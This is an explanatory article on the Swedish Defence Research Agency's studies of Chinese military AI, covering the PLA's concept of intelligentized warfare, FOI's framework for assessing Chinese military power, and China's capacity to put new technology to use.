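# Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) studies of Chinese military AI and intelligentized warfare

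## FOI's Asia Programme and the Chinese idea of intelligentized warfare

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut, FOI) is a government agency that does research for Sweden's defence. Its Asia Programme, a small group of analysts, studies mostly China, including the modernization of the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Communist Party. Chinese leaders and military writers expect artificial intelligence to change how armies fight, and they call the coming form of war "intelligentized warfare". FOI's analysts study this expectation indirectly, by asking how strong the PLA is, how well China puts inventions to use and how it obtains technology from abroad.

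### The agency, its funding and its sources

The Government Offices of Sweden, in *Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI)*, describe the agency's task as research, technology development and inquiries for the "total defence", the Swedish term for military and civil defence together. Oscar Almén, who heads FOI's Asia Programme, described its size at a September 2025 meeting of Swedish China researchers, summarized by the Swedish Institute of International Affairs in *Dialogue among Swedish research organisations on China*. He said FOI had about 1,600 employees, many of them trained in engineering and the natural sciences. Around 300 worked in the Division of Defence Analysis, which includes the Asia Programme. The programme had eight researchers, seven of whom focused on China. Its remit was wider in 2010, when FOI's *Asia Security Studies Programme* covered East Asia, South Asia and the Persian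 Gulf, with themes including nuclear policy, terrorism and energy.

Most of FOI's money comes from the Swedish Armed Forces, but the Ministry of Defence pays for the Asia Programme. For the Armed Forces, FOI has adapted a language model to military planning and tested it with 71 participants, as Nordic Defence Sector reported in *AI can support military planning*. A ministry, by contrast, needs judgements about where China is heading and what that means for Sweden, so its funding tends to favour broad assessments over studies of how any one system is engineered. The funding also makes FOI part of the state whose policy it informs, but the programme publishes most of its research, so outsiders can check much of the reasoning.

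The programme works from open sources, which reveal much more about Chinese intentions than about performance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University observed in 2021 that the PLA routinely advertises its wish to use AI for military advantage while guarding its actual technical capabilities. Christopher Weidacher Hsiung, a researcher at FOI, is more hopeful. In Nordic Defence Sector's *New framework for analyzing Chinese military*, he maintains that useful sources and data exist despite China's limited openness. The two views can both be right, because there is public information about doctrine and organization but usually not about technical details such as the error rate of a target-recognition program.

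In 2019 FOI researchers warned that a Chinese-built satellite station in Kiruna, in northern Sweden, could be serving the Chinese military, as Elmer reported in the *South China Morning Post*. In 2025 FOI presented a framework for analysing Chinese military power, and that September its report *When the People's Republic turns 100*, on China's development towards 2050, opened the researchers' meeting. Almén told the same meeting that recent and ongoing work included technology transfer and China's innovation system. Frida Edvardsson Lampinen and Anders Schröder wrote a report on the innovation system, which FOI introduced in *Viktiga aspekter av Kinas innovationskraft missas* ("Important aspects of China's innovative power are missed"). All these studies approach military AI through wider questions about China, so an account of intelligentized warfare has to draw on Chinese texts and the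 researchers who specialize in them.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

Chinese strategists divide military history by the "form of warfare" (*zhanzheng xingtai*), the prevailing way of fighting in a period. According to Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, the PLA and the Party leadership officially define the current form and base China's military strategy on it and on the region where they expect to fight. In this view, which has Marxist roots, material conditions, above all technology, drive war from one form to the next, and an army that fails to adapt will lose. The usual sequence runs from cold weapons, such as swords, through firearms, mechanization and informatization, with intelligentization next.

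Mechanized forces fight with tanks, aircraft and ships, and win through firepower and manoeuvre. Informatization connects these forces through sensors and networks and gives them precision-guided weapons. Chinese writers call the combined force an "operation system". An informatized army tries to paralyse the enemy's operation system by hitting its critical points, such as radars and command posts, so it does not need to destroy every unit.

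Intelligentized warfare has no single official definition. In one from the PLA's National Defence University, Li Shijiang and his co-authors call it a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods", as translated by Iida in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022). Li Minghai, of the same university, defines it more broadly as integrated warfare with intelligentized weapons and matching strategy, conducted over networks of connected devices on land, at sea, in air and space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. In practice, an informatized force uses networks to carry data to people, who interpret the data and choose what to do, whereas in an intelligentized force software takes over much of the interpreting and some of the choosing.

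PLA writers disagree about how big this break is. Li Shijiang's group ranks it with gunpowder and the steam engine. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA's infantry college, instead describe intelligentized warfare as the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, takes a middle position, arguing that AI is a continuation because it is a kind of information technology, but that it could still bring a revolution if it develops far enough. Iida attributes the dispute to different forecasts about AI. Writers who expect it soon to match or surpass human intelligence see a break, while those who expect it to remain an assistant see a further stage of informatized warfare.

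### The term in official policy

China's 2015 defence white paper described war as evolving towards informatization. It already used the word "intelligent", but for a trend in weapons, as the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* recounts. The State Council Information Office's *China’s National Defense in the New Era* (2019) applied the word to war itself, stating that war is evolving towards informatized warfare, "and intelligent warfare is on the horizon". "Intelligent" in the English edition and "intelligentized", which many researchers use, translate the same Chinese word, *zhinenghua*.

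The paragraph after this famous sentence is quoted less often. In it, the Information Office conceded that the PLA had yet to complete mechanization, urgently needed better informatization and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". It also warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap. The PLA aimed to be largely mechanized by 2020, to have basically completed modernization by 2035 and to have world-class forces by the middle of the century. The three stages therefore overlap, since the PLA was still completing mechanization when its leaders announced intelligentization.

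Xi Jinping's report to the Party congress in October 2022 went further than earlier wording, which had placed intelligent warfare on the horizon. In the English text from the Beijing Municipal Government (2022), Xi told the armed forces to study "informatized and intelligent warfare" and its laws, and to speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The Strategist's *Xi’s CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* likewise judged the report much more specific than the white paper. By March 2026 Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, counted intelligentization among Xi's top priorities.

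Xi also called in 2022 for the military and civilian sectors to share resources. Such sharing is the core of military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and defence research, industry and resources so that each sector can draw on the other. ISDP's *Military-Civil Fusion Is a Key Chinese Strategy with Long-Term Implications* describes the goal as a self-sufficient defence industry with close ties to a strong civilian technology sector. The policy matters for AI because software and chips often have both civilian and military uses.

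### What AI is supposed to change

Chinese writers describe changes at every step from detecting an enemy to attacking, starting with sensing. Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming, both covered in Iida's survey, expect uncrewed systems to search for targets and tell friend from foe on their own. One commentator in *China National Defense Daily* proposes sending uncrewed aircraft ahead of crewed patrol planes at sea, because losing a crewed early-warning aircraft would mean deaths among the crew and would blind the commander.

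As sensors multiply, they produce more data than any staff can read. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, whose 2021 book Puranen and Kukkola draw on at length, see this overload as a main reason to adopt machine learning. Software would combine radar tracks, images, intercepted signals and public information into one account of what is where. It could then pick out possible targets and rank them. In the more ambitious versions, a commander would state a broad objective and the system would return several plans to choose from and improve.

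How much of the decision to hand over is the most contested point. Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science divide the question by level:

- In tactical combat, such as air and missile defence, they would give AI systems command authority, because people react too slowly. They make exceptions for politically sensitive or unusually complex situations.
- In a campaign, meaning a set of linked operations, AI could take over part of the planning, the selection of targets and the allocation of resources.
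- In strategy, people should decide when to start and end combat and should control any weapon that can kill on a large scale.

Others more strongly favour either machines or people. Li Minghai imagines neural networks eventually making strategic decisions without human involvement, while Wang Ronghui, of the PLA's armoured forces academy, insists that people will remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". Iida found no consensus and no settled term for joint decisions by people and machines.

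The writers agree more about the last step, action. In their accounts, uncrewed systems move to the front and people move to the rear. They are most interested in swarms, which are large groups of small drones that coordinate among themselves. Lan Shunzheng, of the Yuanwang think tank, points out that a swarm can keep operating after losing some drones, and that cheap drones can force an enemy to spend heavily on defence.

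A hypothetical example, not taken from the works discussed here, shows how these steps fit together. Suppose a force has to find and destroy a mobile radar that changes position every half hour. In an informatized force, a drone pilot sends live video over the network to a command post, where analysts compare it with a satellite image and intercepted signals and conclude that they have found the radar. An officer proposes a strike, the commander approves it, and a missile unit receives the coordinates within seconds. The network is fast, but people have to identify the target and weigh the evidence, and they must start again if the radar moves in the meantime. In an intelligentized force, a group of drones searches the area, and software on board recognizes the radar and checks it against the intercepted signals. A decision-support program offers the commander three ways to attack, with estimated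 losses. Once the commander picks one, the drones divide the work among themselves, follow the radar if it moves and fill the gap if one of them is shot down. The second force saves time mainly on interpretation, but it also takes on a new risk, because a decoy that fools the software could draw the whole attack before anyone has checked the images.

Puranen and Kukkola acknowledge the same worry in Western research, where some scholars consider present AI too brittle for more than monitoring data and flying drones under supervision. From books, journals and newspapers published between January 2014 and October 2024, they identify six core assumptions held by Chinese authors. The first two are the spread of autonomous weapons and the use of AI in the operation system. Chinese authors also expect shifting groups of people and small machines to replace large units built around costly ships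 and aircraft. They expect both sides to target the minds of commanders and populations in a contest for "supremacy of intelligence", and they expect constant economic, cyber and psychological pressure short of open war. Above all, they expect AI to transform military power itself. Russian authors, whom the article compares with them, mostly treat AI as a valuable addition to familiar methods.

### Policy, theory and fielded capability

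Texts about intelligentized warfare mix what China's leadership has decided, what military writers imagine and what the troops have. Little is public about the leadership's decisions. China published a national AI plan in 2017 with the goal of leading the world by 2030, but Puranen and Kukkola note that it leaves military applications vague and that China has issued no strategy document on them. Official sources describe war as being in the earliest phase of intelligentization and give no date for its full arrival.

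The theorists are less cautious. Hu and Sun expect a first phase, in which AI does routine work such as intelligence analysis, to peak by 2030. They expect drones and small swarms to operate increasingly outside human control around the 2050s, and machines to command whole formations at some unspecified later date. These dates reflect what seemed plausible in 2021, before the rapid advances in AI of the past few years. Pang Hongliang, of the National Defence University, predicts that robotic forces will make war cheaper and therefore easier to start, and imagines great powers fighting with machines at sea or in deserts, far from cities.

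The most consequential of these theories, held by numerous Chinese scholars, is that a first mover in intelligentization could challenge the United States even if only a small share of its forces had made the change. The theory should be treated with some caution because it is attractive to an army whose own government called it far behind. Iida came across no author who thought AI would matter little, but much of the debate takes place in the PLA's official newspaper, where such a view is unlikely to appear.

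Evidence on the third kind of statement, what the troops have, is the hardest to get, and procurement records are the closest substitute so far. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed thousands of requests for proposals, or notices inviting suppliers to offer a product, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the PLA looking for AI in every domain of war. CSET's summary of their work lists decision support, sensor enhancement, data fusion and help with targeting. These are the same steps that the theorists describe, so the PLA is trying to buy what the theory calls for. Many notices set short development times, which The Decoder, in *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, interprets as a preference for quick, fairly cheap experiments over waiting for breakthroughs. However, the notices record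 only what an office wanted to buy, not whether a supplier delivered it or whether soldiers can use it under fire.

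## How FOI assesses Chinese military power, and where AI fits

FOI researchers developed the agency's 2025 framework for analysing Chinese military power on an assignment from the Ministry of Defence. The framework is mainly a method. FOI's coming studies of the PLA will build on it, and analysts can also apply it to other countries. It covers armed forces as a whole, so it includes AI as one of many influences on military power.

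### Why FOI does more than count weapons

According to Nordic Defence Sector, the framework's three parts together cover material resources, doctrine, strategic objectives and organizational conditions. Doctrine is an army's accepted teaching on how to fight, and strategic objectives are what political leaders want their forces to achieve. Organizational conditions ordinarily include the chain of command, training and how units work together.

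Hsiung explained this breadth by saying, "It's not enough to count tanks." Suppose two armies each buy a thousand identical drones. One trains its operators every week and lets junior officers decide where to fly, while the other keeps most of its drones in storage and requires headquarters to approve each flight. An inventory would show two equal forces, although only the first could use its drones well in a fast battle.

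Counting works even less well for AI. Analysts can often spot new tanks or ships in satellite images, but a target-recognition program is invisible from outside, and an army can easily copy it to a whole fleet of drones. An update may make the program better or worse without changing the aircraft. Its performance also depends on data, and therefore partly on organization. Maud Descamps argues that data quality determines how effective AI is, and that the PLA's creation of an Information Support Force illustrates how China increasingly treats data as a military resource. Her September 2026 commentary, *Open by Design, Exposed by Default*, is from the Institute for Security and Development Policy, a Swedish institute separate from FOI. To judge Chinese military AI, an analyst would therefore have to study who collects the data and who may use it, as well as the machines.

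FOI's researchers centre their analysis on the Chinese perspective, asking how China perceives its surroundings, which threats it identifies and how its military handles its own weaknesses. A government builds forces against the dangers it sees, so an outsider who assumes different dangers may misread what the forces are for. The same reasoning applies to AI. If Chinese leaders believe that intelligentized warfare will decide future wars, they will spend money and reorganize units accordingly, even if the belief is wrong.

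Perceptions are hard to observe. Much of the evidence comes from speeches, official papers and military newspapers, and the people who produce these have reasons to flatter their leaders or impress foreign readers. Admissions of weakness are more persuasive because they go against those motives. In its 2019 white paper, for example, China said that the PLA lagged far behind the leading militaries, although an army may also stress its shortcomings to get a larger budget. FOI's question about how the PLA handles weaknesses is useful because it directs attention to what the PLA did after admitting a problem.

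Almén said that FOI's research should complement American research, which dominates the field. The best-known American source is the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, praised the 2025 edition in part for authoritative details on the PCH191, a rocket launcher that China could use against Taiwan. The United States might have to fight in a war over Taiwan, so its analysts have good reason to care which munitions a launcher can fire. A Swedish ministry is more likely to need a judgement about China's overall direction and its consequences for Europe. A separate framework also helps Swedish officials notice assumptions in American work that they might otherwise adopt. But the framework doesn't by itself give them separate evidence, and a small group working from open sources will probably still depend on the Pentagon for many technical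 details.

### An illustration: uncrewed systems at the Beijing parade

When FOI presented the framework, Almén pointed to a recent military parade in Beijing as a sign of how quickly China had modernized its forces. China held the parade on 3 September 2025 to mark 80 years since the victory over Japan. It was the country's most significant in six years, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Understanding China's Victory Day Military Parade*, which lists autonomous warfare systems among the weapons unveiled. The parade is a good test case for the subjects the framework covers, but the illustration that follows is not FOI's analysis.

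If a large drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters is carried past the stands on a truck, an analyst would probably begin with material resources. Photographs allow estimates of the drone's length and wingspan, and its shape hints at its speed and how visible it is to radar. They don't establish whether the object on the truck can fly, how many more exist or what software it runs. Autonomy is especially hard to check because a drone that a pilot steers by radio can look exactly like one that chooses its own route and targets, and the same airframe could do either after a software update.

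To assess doctrine and strategic objectives, the analyst would ask what the PLA wants the drone to do. Its presence in the parade is some evidence, because the leadership chose what to show and to whom. In *PLA’s Unmanned Warfare Trajectory from 2019 to 2025 Military Parade*, Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, interprets the event as strategic signalling to the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and Western countries, and the display of uncrewed systems as an attempt at deterrence. A government that wants to deter others benefits if they overestimate its weapons, so the parade is better evidence of the impression China wanted to make than of its war plans.

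The analyst would then look for texts about how the drone should fight. PLA theorists disagree about how much authority to give machines. A training manual might require a pilot in a nearby fighter to control the drone, or allow the drone to continue an attack after losing contact. The analyst would learn more about the role of AI from either rule than from any photograph.

A parade is least useful for assessing organization. The analyst would want to know which unit operates the drone, how often it flies with crewed aircraft, who repairs it and what its crew does when an enemy jams the radio link. Driving a truck down an avenue in formation doesn't demonstrate any of this. The Strategist's *As China’s military shows off a mighty arsenal, its people are untested* (2025) similarly concluded that the parade as a whole gave striking images of a modernizing force but little evidence of the military's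 ability to use the weapons. Reports of exercises would be a better source, particularly if they described failures.

Comparing several parades gives somewhat firmer evidence than looking at one. Narang follows the PLA's uncrewed systems from the 2019 parade to the 2025 parade. A wider range of types over those six years would suggest sustained investment, though part of any change could come from the PLA choosing to reveal systems it had previously hidden.

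### A modern force with little experience

According to Nordic Defence Sector, FOI's main conclusion about China's military strengths is that the country has moved quickly from an underfunded military with outdated equipment to a modern force with advanced systems. But FOI also finds that the PLA lacks combat experience, and judges its ability to cooperate with other countries to be limited.

Nordic Defence Sector's account doesn't connect these weaknesses to AI, but both could plausibly affect how well China uses it. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, long before its present equipment existed. A decision-support program for a war at sea would therefore have to rely largely on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. If the exercises are too predictable, the program may work well in training but fail against an enemy who behaves differently. Officers without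 combat experience may also find it harder to recognize bad advice from a machine. China's rivals share part of the problem, though, because no great power has fought another with today's AI.

China's limited cooperation with other countries matters most if it fights alongside them. Partners who want to use a common AI system have to share data, agree on formats and trust each other with sensitive information, all of which takes practice. Limited cooperation would matter less in a war near China's own coast, where China might fight largely alone while the United States would probably need bases and help from allies.

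How strong the PLA appears also depends on where it would have to fight. A 2025 Royal Danish Defence College report examined three capabilities needed to project power around the world: aircraft carriers, operational logistics, and command and control. It found that the PLA is still far from being able to sustain high-intensity operations globally. The college also expects China to hold larger and more complex exercises far from home, and Danish forces to meet the PLA more often as a result. For operations closer to China, Clingendael's *China’s World Class Military in the Indo Pacific* (2026), a Dutch study, notes that China has given priority to the branches that matter for projecting power into the Taiwan Strait and beyond. The two studies are compatible with each other and with FOI's mixed verdict, because a force that is formidable a few hundred kilometres from its bases can still struggle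 to supply a fleet on the other side of the world.

AI could help more with some of the problems in the Danish report than with others. It might speed up command and control by sorting reports and comparing plans, and it could predict when ships will need fuel or spare parts. But it can't replace the tankers, ports and repair yards that a distant operation requires. If the report is right about the bottlenecks, even large advances in military AI would change the balance around Taiwan sooner than they would give China global reach.

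### Testing the picture against procurement records

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul used purchasing notices to study what the PLA wants from AI, and found demand in every domain of war. Their study is a useful check on FOI's broader picture because purchasing notices have a more practical purpose than parades and doctrinal texts, which address an audience. A supplier has to understand from the notice what an office wants.

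The findings support FOI's view of rapid modernization in one respect, because they show that interest in AI extends well beyond a few theorists to the offices that spend money. They also suggest weaknesses, since an office that requests software to combine data from different sensors probably doesn't yet have a satisfactory program for it. A long list of requests could therefore come from an army that is advancing fast, has far to go, or both.

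Several steps separate a request from a working system. If a naval office asks for a program that recognizes ships in radar images, a supplier has to win the contract, obtain suitable images and build the program, and the office has to test it. The navy must then connect it to existing radars, which may store data in incompatible formats. Crews have to learn when the program makes mistakes, and their commanders have to decide whether an officer must confirm each identification before firing. The project could fail at any of these steps and still appear in a count of notices. In an FOI press release, Anders Schröder described a related hypothetical in which the Chinese military rushes an advanced AI system into use without proper training.

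Public notices may also miss some of the PLA's most advanced work, because the PLA has good reason to keep its most sensitive purchases secret. They could also overstate the overall effort if many are for small experiments that lead nowhere. The number of notices is therefore a poor measure of capability. Contract awards, repeat orders and exercise reports that mention a delivered product would be stronger evidence, because each would show that a project had passed a further stage.

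### Satellites and factories

Two other FOI reports cover things that military AI needs to be useful on a large scale, the first of which is space. Nordic Defence Sector reports that FOI found China has become the second-largest space power, after the United States, over the past two decades and continues to expand its civilian and military activities. According to FOI, China views space as a strategic military arena. Its BeiDou navigation system has more satellites than the American GPS, and it is developing "mega-constellations", very large satellite networks similar to the American Starlink. FOI researcher Anna Maria Wårlind also pointed to China's space station, which the country controls alone, as a sign of its position.

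These conclusions are about satellites, and their relevance to AI is a fairly direct inference. Drones far from their base need positioning data and instructions, and satellites can provide both, along with the images that recognition software analyses. A constellation of thousands of satellites would be harder to disable than one of a few dozen, since losing several would leave most of the network working. But more satellites don't automatically mean better service, and heavy dependence on them would give an enemy another target. The Norwegian Intelligence Service's *Focus24* (2024) describes a similar Chinese interest in space and AI. It reports that Beijing sees space as decisive in future conflicts and that, in Chinese thinking, big data and AI are meant to achieve information superiority.

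FOI's *Defence Industrial Outlook 2025*, also written for the Ministry of Defence, compares the industries that would have to build such systems. According to Nordic Defence Sector, it ranks the American defence industry as the most sophisticated and comprehensive, with China rapidly closing the capability gap. Anton Hammarstedt, a co-author, expects the United States to keep first place. Russia retains expertise in some areas, but sanctions and shortages are weakening its industry.

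An industrial ranking is an imperfect guide to AI. It matters for drones, because a plan to overwhelm an enemy with cheap machines works only if factories can replace the losses. But defence companies may matter less for AI software, much of which comes from civilian firms. A country could therefore be behind in fighter engines and nearly leading in image recognition, or the reverse.

### China towards 2050

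*When the People's Republic turns 100* looks further ahead than FOI's other studies of China. According to its subtitle, it assesses China's development and its relations with the United States towards 2050. The anniversary falls in 2049, close to the Party's target date for having a world-class military. The study covers much more than the armed forces, which matters for AI because China's economic growth and its relationship with Washington affect how much it can invest and which foreign technology it can buy.

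Clingendael used the same 2049 anniversary for a narrower study. It presents three scenarios for how the Indo-Pacific could be affected if China achieves its geopolitical and military objectives by then, and examines the risks for the Netherlands, the European Union and NATO. Such scenarios help governments prepare for China's success, but they can't show how likely it is.

AI makes any 25-year forecast more uncertain. Hu and Sun expect drones to operate increasingly outside human control in the 2050s. If that happened a decade or two earlier, it could change the military balance well before the centenary. A long delay would leave China with a more conventional force than its theorists imagine. A planner in Stockholm would probably benefit more from watching for signs of which course China is on than from settling on a date.

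On 17 September 2025, specialists from Swedish universities, think tanks and government agencies that study China met at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. In the first part of the meeting, they used FOI's long-range study as the starting point for discussing possible scenarios for China's future. This suggests that they found the study useful, although the published summary doesn't record whether they agreed with it. Some participants work on related questions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute examines competition between the United States and China in AI and semiconductors, and researchers at the Swedish Defence University have studied the changing role of the Chinese military in society.

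## FOI on whether China can put new technology to use

China's strength by the middle of the century depends partly on how well it uses what its researchers invent. *Innovation Capacity in the People's Republic of China*, an FOI report by Frida Edvardsson Lampinen and Anders Schröder, addresses this problem. According to its subtitle, it covers the literature that assesses innovation and China's strategic ambitions in governing science and technology. As FOI presents it, the report's main conclusion is that Western opinion has swung from seeing China as almost incapable of innovation to seeing it as the most innovative country in the world, and that this view misses what innovation is in practice.

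### From copier to scientific superpower

Edvardsson Lampinen writes that until about ten years ago there was near-consensus that China had no real capacity for innovation, largely because of the Communist Party's authoritarian rule. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists the usual reasons, including censorship and schools that emphasized memorization. It cites a 2014 warning in the *Harvard Business Review* that a rule requiring a Party official in every company with more than 50 employees could hinder normal competition. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, says Europeans expected open markets and democratic freedom to keep them ahead because they thought China's system rewarded loyalty over inventiveness.

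The Washington think tank ITIF (2019) described a split between those who believed China could only copy and those who saw it following Japan and South Korea towards leadership. The first group saw little reason to worry about Chinese subsidies or theft of intellectual property.

The second camp has since gained ground. ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024) concluded that China led in some areas but not overall, and that its companies would probably equal or surpass Western ones in many others within a decade or so. STINT (2025), a Swedish foundation for international research cooperation, compared the leading research universities and described China as a dominant force in science. Karlgren's *Ny rapport* ("New report", December 2026) covered a study that rates China strong in 32 of 39 strategic areas, under a headline saying that "we" still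 underestimate the country.

FOI's analysts attribute the change partly to a surge in Chinese scientific papers and patent applications. Edvardsson Lampinen says the question now is whether China became a scientific superpower because of authoritarian rule or in spite of it. But the old view and the new one are both mostly about invention. The sceptics expected the political system to prevent it, and many of their successors treat a large number of inventions as proof of success. Neither group has paid much attention to whether the inventions make factories or brigades work better.

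### What papers and patents measure

Schröder says that most quantitative comparisons between China and the West measure only inventiveness, the ability to produce new ideas and devices. In Schröder's account, innovation also includes how people put an invention to use and what effect it has in the marketplace or workplace, which is much harder to quantify.

A scientific paper shows that researchers have a result a journal considered worth publishing. A patent application shows that somebody wants exclusive rights to an invention, not that the invention is new or that anyone will build it. Incentives also affect both counts. If a city paid companies a bonus for each patent application, companies would file more even if their engineers had no more ideas than before.

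Suppose an institute develops a program that predicts when helicopter engines will fail. The researchers publish a paper and apply for a patent, so the counts of papers and patents each rise by one. The benefit to the armed forces depends on whether mechanics believe the predictions, spare parts arrive in time and more helicopters can fly as a result. To find out, an analyst would need maintenance records from before and after the program was introduced, and preferably interviews with the mechanics. The PLA is unlikely to provide either, so the qualitative research that Schröder calls for is especially hard to do on the organization that matters most to FOI.

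*The Fat Tech Dragon*, an American study from CSIS, relies mainly on broad quantitative measures because they make it easier to follow trends and compare countries. It also covers commercial performance and draws on interviews, so FOI's criticism applies to it only in part.

The choice of measure can also change the answer. In a report covered by the South China Morning Post, ITIF put China's innovation in 2020 at 139 per cent of the American level, but at about three quarters after adjusting for the size of each country's economy and population. The figures for 2010 were 78 and 58 per cent, so China gained on the United States by both measures. The total is probably more relevant to military power, because an opponent faces all of a country's technology, not its average per person. But it doesn't measure how much of that technology reaches the troops in a form they can use.

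### A new AI system in an untrained force

Schröder illustrates the distinction with a hypothetical AI system rushed into the Chinese military. In it, domestic researchers have developed a cutting-edge system, which demonstrates China's inventiveness, but the troops lack proper training and their leaders expect immediate results. According to Schröder, this can create uncertainty, lead to parallel systems and weaken military effectiveness.

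Schröder gives only this outline, but an imagined air defence centre helps show how each step could lead to the next. Officers there need four minutes to identify an aircraft using the old procedure. A new program takes thirty seconds and is right more often. However, nobody has taught the officers when it tends to be wrong, such as when two aircraft fly close together, so they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Some accept everything it suggests, while others stop trusting it after the first obvious mistake and ignore it even when it is right.

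The cautious officers keep the old procedure running as a check, so the centre now has two systems. If they use one after the other, identification takes four and a half minutes instead of four, and longer when the results differ and somebody has to choose between them. A neighbouring centre that trusts the program completely may send headquarters a conflicting report about the same aircraft.

The demand for immediate results makes these problems harder to correct. A commander who has promised quick success has a reason to report that the program works well. The developers then don't learn about the errors, and headquarters may order the program for more centres. The force ends up slower and less sure of what it sees, even though the program identifies aircraft better than the officers do.

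Any army that buys software could make these mistakes. Whether the PLA is more likely to make them depends on how hard its leaders push for quick adoption and how freely its officers can report failure. Haste also has an advantage, since a unit that adopts an imperfect program early will discover its faults early. Haste does the most harm when users lack training or don't report problems.

### Party control and its results

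FOI's analysts see a conflict between ambition and usefulness in Chinese research policy as a whole. Xi Jinping and the Party blame weak science and technology for much of the national humiliation that they say China suffered before 1949. They want China to become self-reliant and encourage inventions that would make foreign companies and institutions dependent on it. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung 2025) describes an enormous investment intended to rival and eventually surpass the United States. Schröder says that China has not quite achieved this and still needs international partners, whom its aggressive acquisition of foreign technology can drive away.

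Edvardsson Lampinen cites observers who argue that political pressure on companies to follow the Party's goals leads to invention for its own sake. A company can show progress towards a national target with a patent or a prototype, whether or not any customer wants the product. They also believe that the Party's regulation limits how much China benefits from its huge population and domestic market and its dynamic, entrepreneurial companies, strengths that many other countries lack. These strengths probably help China more in using inventions than in making them, because companies that compete for many customers soon discover which products work. If so, tighter control could do considerable damage without lowering the number of patents.

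Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes a related problem in industry. Beijing sets priorities and local authorities carry them out, which gives provinces and cities strong incentives to expand capacity and support local companies. The board expects the causes of overcapacity to remain under the latest five-year plan, which prioritizes technological self-reliance. However, Chinese policymakers do consider how new technology will be applied. MERICS (2023), a German institute that studies China, found that they were trying to connect every step of what they call the innovation chain.

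The best argument against FOI's account of Party control is that state direction has also produced leading industries. *China's technological development* (Sinkkonen 2025), published by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), describes a government that balances free innovation against directing resources to strategic sectors. Sinkkonen credits this model with China's leadership in electric vehicles, batteries and the number of AI patents. Political control over business and research has increased since the crackdown on technology companies in the early 2020s, but private companies have taken on a larger role in research and development.

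The electric vehicles are evidence that China puts its inventions to use. People buy and drive them, so they count as innovation even by FOI's broad definition. The patents are weaker evidence because they measure inventiveness. AI models that people can use are more convincing, and Wang and colleagues cite the release of language models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, together with ChatGPT-4, as a sign of AI's rapid progress between January 2024 and July 2025. Sinkkonen expects American export controls on advanced chips to hinder Chinese AI only in the short term, if at all, and thinks they may make China more self-reliant in the long term.

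Success in these markets doesn't prove that the PLA can adopt AI well. A car company learns every month whether customers want its cars, while an army may wait decades for a war to test its equipment. Sinkkonen also judges that military-civil fusion has had limited success overall. But a strong civilian economy can help an army even if its officers are slow to master new software. Another FIIA study argues that a society's broader innovation system, including its manufacturing, can provide a more lasting strategic advantage, because faster wars require societies to adapt and produce quickly.

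### What Chinese military writers report

Chinese experts' complaints help test whether adoption is really the difficulty. For the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI.

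Several of the obstacles were organizational, and a better algorithm would not remove them. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military kept some data on paper and seldom digitized it, so other units couldn't use it to train their systems. Others complained that developers worked in "scattered and chaotic conditions" without common standards, or that the PLA lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons. Other obstacles were technical. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance rated domestic sensors well below the best foreign ones, and many authors doubted that AI systems could explain their conclusions or resist deliberate deception. The articles support FOI's emphasis on adoption, but they also show that China had trouble with invention.

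They are less useful for judging Schröder's point about training, because Bresnick did not analyze workforce problems. Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that openly criticizing the PLA can harm a career. This is reasonable, but an author might recommend better sensors simply because every army wants them. The American military seemed to face many of the same problems, so the complaints don't establish that China is worse at adopting new technology than its main rival.

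Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and found concern about training. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that the quality of the users determines whether intelligentized operations succeed. Users have to ask appropriate questions, understand a model's limits and establish who is accountable, since the model can't take responsibility. Other writers fear "information cocoons", in which officers overlook any explanation that the AI system doesn't present. These worries closely resemble the uncertainty in Schröder's hypothetical and show that at least some people in the PLA recognize the danger.

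Their proposed remedies include standard courses, a library of teaching cases and temporary postings to national construction projects that use AI. The PLA has also begun to act, announcing in June 2025 that a college for information and communication would become a university under the Information Support Force and train technical officers in subjects such as big data.

Evidence of actual use is uneven. Local units of the army, navy and air force have reported using AI to manage warehouses. Wang and colleagues found only concepts in PLA publications for using AI to speed up combat decisions or help many machines cooperate. In January 2026, state television reported that military researchers were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones, but such tests are still some way from routine use by ordinary troops. This fits FOI's argument that there can be a large gap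 between inventing a technology and using it. Secrecy could also explain the pattern, because an army has more reason to hide AI used for targeting than AI used in warehouses.

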